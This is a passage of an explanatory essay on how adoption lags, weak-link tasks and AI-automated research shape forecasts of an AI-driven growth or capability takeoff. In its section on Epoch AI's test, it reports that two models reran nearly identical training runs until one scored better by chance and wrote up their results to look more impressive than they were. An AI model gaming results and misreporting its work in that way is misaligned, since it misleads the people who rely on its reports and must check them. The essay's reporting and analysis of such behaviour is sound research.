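Making discovery ten times faster saves 4.5 years, while merely doubling the speed of adoption saves 7.5. Even instant discovery could save only 5. Programmers know this rule as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process takes

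1 − f + f/s

times as long as before. Discovery is a sixth of the chain, so a tenfold speed-up there leaves 85 per cent of the original time.

The steps can overlap, as they did for the Covid-19 vaccines, and some techniques skip most of them. For example, a better rule for assigning jobs to computers can go from discovery to daily use within months. The calculation also holds the length of the later steps fixed, but they could take longer if many more findings lengthen the queues at laboratories and regulators.

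### Delaying growth and slowing it

The chain shows when one technique arrives, which is different from how fast the economy grows. Suppose that discoveries have been adding 2 per cent a year to what the economy could produce, that AI raises this to 6 per cent from today, and that every discovery takes 25 years to reach common use. For the next 25 years firms adopt techniques that people discovered before AI, and output keeps growing at 2 per cent. It then grows at 6 per cent. With a fixed lag of L years,

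growth in practice this year = growth in discovery L years ago

so the lag determines when the acceleration arrives but has no effect on the eventual rate. Someone who expects adoption to stay slow can therefore still expect explosive growth in the end. Shortening the lag has the opposite effect. If discovery adds 2 per cent a year, getting every technique into use 7.5 years sooner raises output by about 16 per cent once, after which growth returns to 2 per cent.

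A lag does lower the growth rate if inventors have to see one version in use before they can make the next. Suppose each version is 35 per cent better than the last. If a version takes ten years to develop, introduce and learn from, the technique improves by about 3 per cent a year. If it takes five years, the rate is about 6 per cent. In the absorption model, too, the lag lowered the growth rate once discovery depended on practice.

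Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over which lags slow AI development itself. If AI developers can keep improving their models without waiting for hospitals and factories to use them, slow adoption only postpones a growth takeoff. If they can't, slow adoption also slows the improvement of the models.

### AI research, where the discoverer is also the user

AI research is the clearest case of a short loop. A company that finds a better way to train models can use it in its next model. It doesn't need to persuade customers, get a regulator's approval or rebuild a factory, so most of the adoption lag disappears. The remaining time goes to having ideas, running experiments and checking the results.

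AI has already taken over much of the routine work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. According to Infobae's account of an October securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

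Anthropic has also tried to measure research as a whole, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). The scale came from Epoch AI, which has used it to rate more than sixty tasks in AI research. By August 2026 Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

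That is a very fast rise, though Claude was rating itself. The rise is also weak evidence of how much faster research became. If the tasks were all the same size and the ones Claude led took no time, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, assuming nothing else changed. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe its research was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

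Code output can rise forty-five-fold while progress less than doubles, because other steps haven't kept up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had become the bottleneck. Deciding what to try next is also slow, though AI is improving at it. In a company experiment on difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step held up against the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

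Outsiders can only partly check these claims. METR reviewed private data at Anthropic and thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

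### Can models invent a training method?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could carry out the whole research process (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on the specialised chips that train AI. Each had to invent a method for further training an existing model, and the method had to beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

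GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent ignoring how much its method slowed training. Most of that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look more impressive than they were. Newer models that had apparently memorised the human paper did better but still couldn't match its results, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

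This was one task, and a company can benefit from many small improvements without matching a notable paper. But the misleading write-ups slow research because a person has to check everything. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the projects' original authors rejected the results.

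AI does much better when a computer can quickly score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in small models. Each experiment took about half an hour on one chip, and public tests measured success. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

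Research also depends on computing power, since more ideas are of limited use without enough chips to test them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if staff worked about 5 times as fast, and takes a rival model to imply about 8 times. Anthropic's estimate implies around 40 times. These figures are so far apart that even a perfect measurement of how much AI helps staff would leave the effect on progress uncertain.

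Whether the loop then speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists often write the growth rate of ideas as

growth = constant × R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort, A is the stock of ideas, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, and a 1 per cent better A provides 1 per cent more R, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β and slows when it is smaller. For the American economy as a whole, Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic set λ at 1 and β at 2.86, which would make the loop fade. AI research may be different, because better models can raise effective effort more than proportionally and companies keep buying chips. Nobody has a reliable estimate of β there.

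### Whether AI has to learn from use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses, they divide progress into inventing methods, building products, getting people to use them, and adapting organisations and laws. They argue that developers can't complete the early steps without feedback from the later ones.

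Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, an AI system that surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken more than two decades. Engineers had to test the cars on real roads to find out what went wrong. Similarly, a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what AI would need to learn is unwritten know-how inside organisations, and that people will rightly refuse to let anyone run experiments on patients or whole economies at high speed.

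If AI needs feedback from use in each field to improve, slow adoption would hold back AI itself. This is the best argument for a slow takeoff. It fits medicine and driving well, but it fits AI research less well, because the users are the developers and most tests run on a computer. It is unclear whether skill gained in fields like AI research carries over to others. People who expect fast progress think that a model that is superb at programming will have learned to plan and correct itself in ways that help in almost any field, so it will need much less feedback from each new one.

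Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI could far exceed people at many real-world tasks. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are evidence against that view, but mathematics has unusually clear tests, and the results are weak evidence about their main examples, predicting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Their case for slow adoption doesn't depend on AI having such limits, because even a brilliant model would need someone to give it access to a hospital's records and take responsibility for its mistakes.

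Competition could speed up adoption. If a few firms let AI run most of their work and do much better, others will have to do the same or close. Uber grew by disregarding taxi laws, and AI companies might try something similar. That is more likely in software or advertising than in surgery, because hospitals can't ignore the rules.

### Workers who bring their own know-how

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the strongest case against long adoption lags. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), he argued that people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is that models lack the necessary abilities. He said a model that could do everything an employee does would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a firm's documents and messages in minutes, and a firm that found a good one could copy it. Second Thoughts cites an earlier version of the idea, in which Google makes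 a million copies of the AI equivalents of its best engineers, with their tacit knowledge intact.

On this view, adopting AI is more like hiring a worker than buying a machine, which is the comparison economists have been using. A firm that hires an electrician gets someone who already has the skills, whereas a firm that bought an electric motor had to learn how to use it. In the data that Korinek and colleagues use, American employers fill about 65 per cent of job openings within a month. If firms could take on AI as they take on staff, adoption lags might be weeks. AI could also put other techniques into use, for instance by replacing a hospital's old records system or training its staff on a new machine. That would shorten the longest step in the chain for every technique, including those unrelated to AI.

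The argument depends on AI that can do a whole job, and current models can't. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models Epoch AI's regular work, and the best averaged 65 per cent against the standard expected of staff. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent a few weeks later, but that no model met the standard on any task. New employees are also useful partly because they improve with experience, which models struggled to do on a complex board game described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

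These are gaps in ability, so Patel can accept them all. They also suggest that today's slow adoption is weak evidence about later adoption. A firm has to reorganise the rest of a job around a tool that does 80 per cent of it, but may not need to reorganise anything for a tool that does the whole job. If that is right, adoption could be slow for years and then speed up suddenly.

Some of the lag would remain. Copying a model spreads only the know-how it has picked up, and workers may keep the most valuable details to themselves. To do an electrician's job, an AI would also need a way to handle tools and wiring. And most jobs are in organisations where other people must agree to changes, and even a capable AI can't always get them to agree.

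### The slowest task

Even complete adoption might raise output less than expected. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, note that machines have been taking over tasks for at least 200 years. In their simplest model, long-run growth in output per worker is g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. Automation should raise α and therefore growth. But neither α nor growth showed a clear upward trend over most of the twentieth century, even though automation continued.

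Their explanation draws on William Baumol's "cost disease". When farming became far more productive, food became cheap and its share of spending shrank, so further progress in farming added less to growth. Growth came to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists often call such tasks weak links. For example, if a building firm's architect worked a hundred times as fast, the firm would still have to wait for its bricklayers.

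How much this matters depends on how easily people can do more of one task to make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI makes tasks with a share s of total cost a times as productive, and workers move to wherever they are most useful, output rises by a factor of

[(1 − s) + s × a^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

The table shows the result when AI makes the affected tasks a hundred times as productive.

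| Elasticity σ | AI improves half of all work | AI improves 90% of all work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.0 times the output | 9.2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 28 times |
| 1 (easy substitution) | 10 times | 63 times |

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5, at which even infinitely good AI for half of all work would only quadruple output. They say that estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and that Jones and Tonetti (2026) infer an even lower figure from data on how firms combine workers and machines.

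Fourfold growth would still be enormous, so weak links limit the total gain but need not rule out a period of rapid growth, which could last as long as AI kept taking over the remaining tasks. The last column shows that going from half of all work to 90 per cent adds far more than the first half did. With weak links, the timing of a takeoff depends mainly on when machines can do the hardest essential tasks, many of which are physical.

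Aghion and colleagues show that if discovery needs some steps that AI can't speed up, those steps can prevent explosive growth even when AI does nearly everything else. Testing is one example, with drugs and crystals still waiting for it. In AI research, the limits seem to be computing power and careful checking.

### Growth from automation rather than research

Some economists and AI researchers expect a growth takeoff but think research will contribute little to it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Research is about 3.5 per cent of American GDP, while wages are about 60 per cent, so AI that does ordinary work throughout the economy would have a much larger direct effect than AI that does only research. Researchers also need many of the same skills as other workers, so AI that can do all of their work could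 probably do most other jobs.

Growth could then come from building more machines. Extra machines now add less and less because there aren't enough people to use them. If machines could do every job, that limit would disappear, and growth would be roughly

share of output invested ÷ machines needed per unit of output − depreciation

Capital in the United States is worth about 3.5 years of output, and about 5 per cent of it wears out each year. Investing a quarter of output therefore gives the usual growth of about 2 per cent a year. If the economy invested half its output, it would grow at about 9 per cent, or at 24 per cent if machines also became twice as productive for their cost. None of this requires further discoveries, so the discovery and development lags do not affect these growth rates.

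This route depends entirely on adoption. AI that speeds research can start in a few companies, but broad automation has to reach warehouses, kitchens and building sites, and someone has to build the robots. That may be why Erdil's dates are later than those of people who expect research to drive the takeoff. In a November 2026 debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

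Supporters of the research route reply that faster research compounds, so its current share of GDP is a poor guide to its eventual effect. They add that better AI would also design the robots. The two views may describe successive stages, with AI research speeding up first and broad automation following once AI can do most jobs.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, make the role of adoption explicit. One of the economists is the same Charles Jones who worked on weak links with Aghion. In their model, the gain from AI depends on the product

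tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks people do with AI × gain per task

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of all tasks, weighted by pay, and that people used it for about 10 per cent of those. Their three scenarios for the start of 2030 are not predictions and have no probabilities attached.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
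| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Time for use to go from 10% to 90% | 19 years | 9 years | 6 years |

The last row follows from the assumed S-curves. The same rise would take about 30 years at the pace electric motors spread through American factories. So AI spreads faster than electric motors did even in the modest scenario, and five times as fast in the extreme one. This is a strong assumption, but not an absurd one, because software doesn't require new factories.

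Greater AI ability and wider adoption raise GDP much more together than separately. If people in the extreme scenario used AI for only 20 per cent of the tasks it could affect, with nothing else changed, the paper's equations would put GDP at most 12 per cent above the path without AI, instead of 32. If adoption reached 60 per cent but AI was otherwise as in the modest scenario, GDP would be about 5 per cent higher. A capability takeoff without fast adoption would therefore produce a good but not unprecedented decade for the economy.

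In the model by Korinek and colleagues, faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger than without AI. Research spending follows a fixed path as a share of GDP, so it gets extra resources only as the economy grows, and new ideas take a long time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call this a lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They instead include any self-improvement by AI in the assumed gain per task. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside economist thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. If the lags are fixed, though, one should expect a small effect by 2030 even if the eventual effect is huge.

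The 15.4 per cent growth is also transitional, because it comes from AI spreading through office and professional work in a model that excludes rapid progress in robotics. Once people used AI for nearly all such work, growth would depend on further gains per task or on robots.

### The lag in each forecast

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has the shortest lags. AI automates its own research during 2027 and far exceeds people by around the end of that year. In one of its two endings, governments then set up special economic zones with little regulation, and AI directs the conversion of car factories to make robots. Physical construction still takes time, but the usual waits for approval, reorganisation and training mostly disappear. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later, mainly because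 the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In 2026 it moved partly back towards its earlier dates. These revisions concern the automation of AI research and largely keep the assumption of fast adoption.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had earlier thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but changed position partly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

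The Forecasting Research Institute asked panels of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panels answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results. The criterion is also strict, since the date would be delayed if AI fell short in even one occupation.

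| Forecast | Kind of takeoff | What it implies about lags |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Both, in quick succession | Almost none in AI research; adoption within a few years because AI manages it |
| Patel | Capability by 2030 | Short in research; short in adoption once AI can do whole jobs |
| Erdil | Growth, through full automation around 2040 | Discovery matters little; most of the wait is for AI that can do all work |
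| Forecasting Research Institute's panels | Capability around 2050 | Long wait for ability in the hardest occupations; adoption not included |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Growth by 2030 | Use spreads in about 6 years; research effects arrive later |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | Neither | Use spreads in about 19 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Neither; gradual change | Decades, and slow adoption also slows AI |

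Patel and the panels both give dates for AI capability, not for a rise in growth. Someone could accept Patel's 2030 and add fifteen years for adoption, or accept the panels' dates and expect strong growth well before then from AI that is excellent at most jobs but not all.

### What would tell them apart

We can't yet tell from economic statistics which of these views is right. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. A quiet labour market is therefore consistent with both the modest scenario and the early part of the extreme one. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists say we could learn which path the economy is on in the next year or two. Their S-curves imply that by mid-2028 people would use AI for about 15 per cent of the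 tasks it can affect in the modest scenario, 24 per cent in the substantial one and 33 per cent in the extreme one.

The most useful evidence about a capability takeoff would come from repeated tests like Epoch AI's, using human methods that the models have never seen. If AI began to match those methods and report its results honestly, the case for *AI 2027* and for Patel's dates would be much stronger. Evidence that AI progress had doubled or trebled without a matching increase in computing power would also strengthen that case, but evidence that each engineer was producing more code would add little. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also finds that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

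Adoption data would be more informative once AI could do some whole jobs to a professional standard. If firms, including small ones with no technical staff, then gave those jobs to AI within months, Patel's comparison with hiring would look right. If they took many years even where AI was clearly cheaper and just as good, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case. Their stronger claim, that AI has to learn from use, would gain support if models improved quickly in programming and mathematics but improved in medicine only after hospitals had used them for some time.

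Weak links would affect pay and prices. Work that AI does well would get cheaper and take a smaller share of spending, while people would spend more on the work it can't do. In the extreme scenario, wages for office and professional work are 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, while wages for other work are 34 per cent higher. If total output rose almost in line with AI's gains on individual tasks, the slow tasks would be less of a constraint than Aghion and colleagues suggest.

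Erdil's view would gain support if growth and investment rose together across many industries, including those that do little research, and if robots spread through ordinary workplaces. If growth rose while investment stayed near a quarter of output, better techniques would be the more likely cause.
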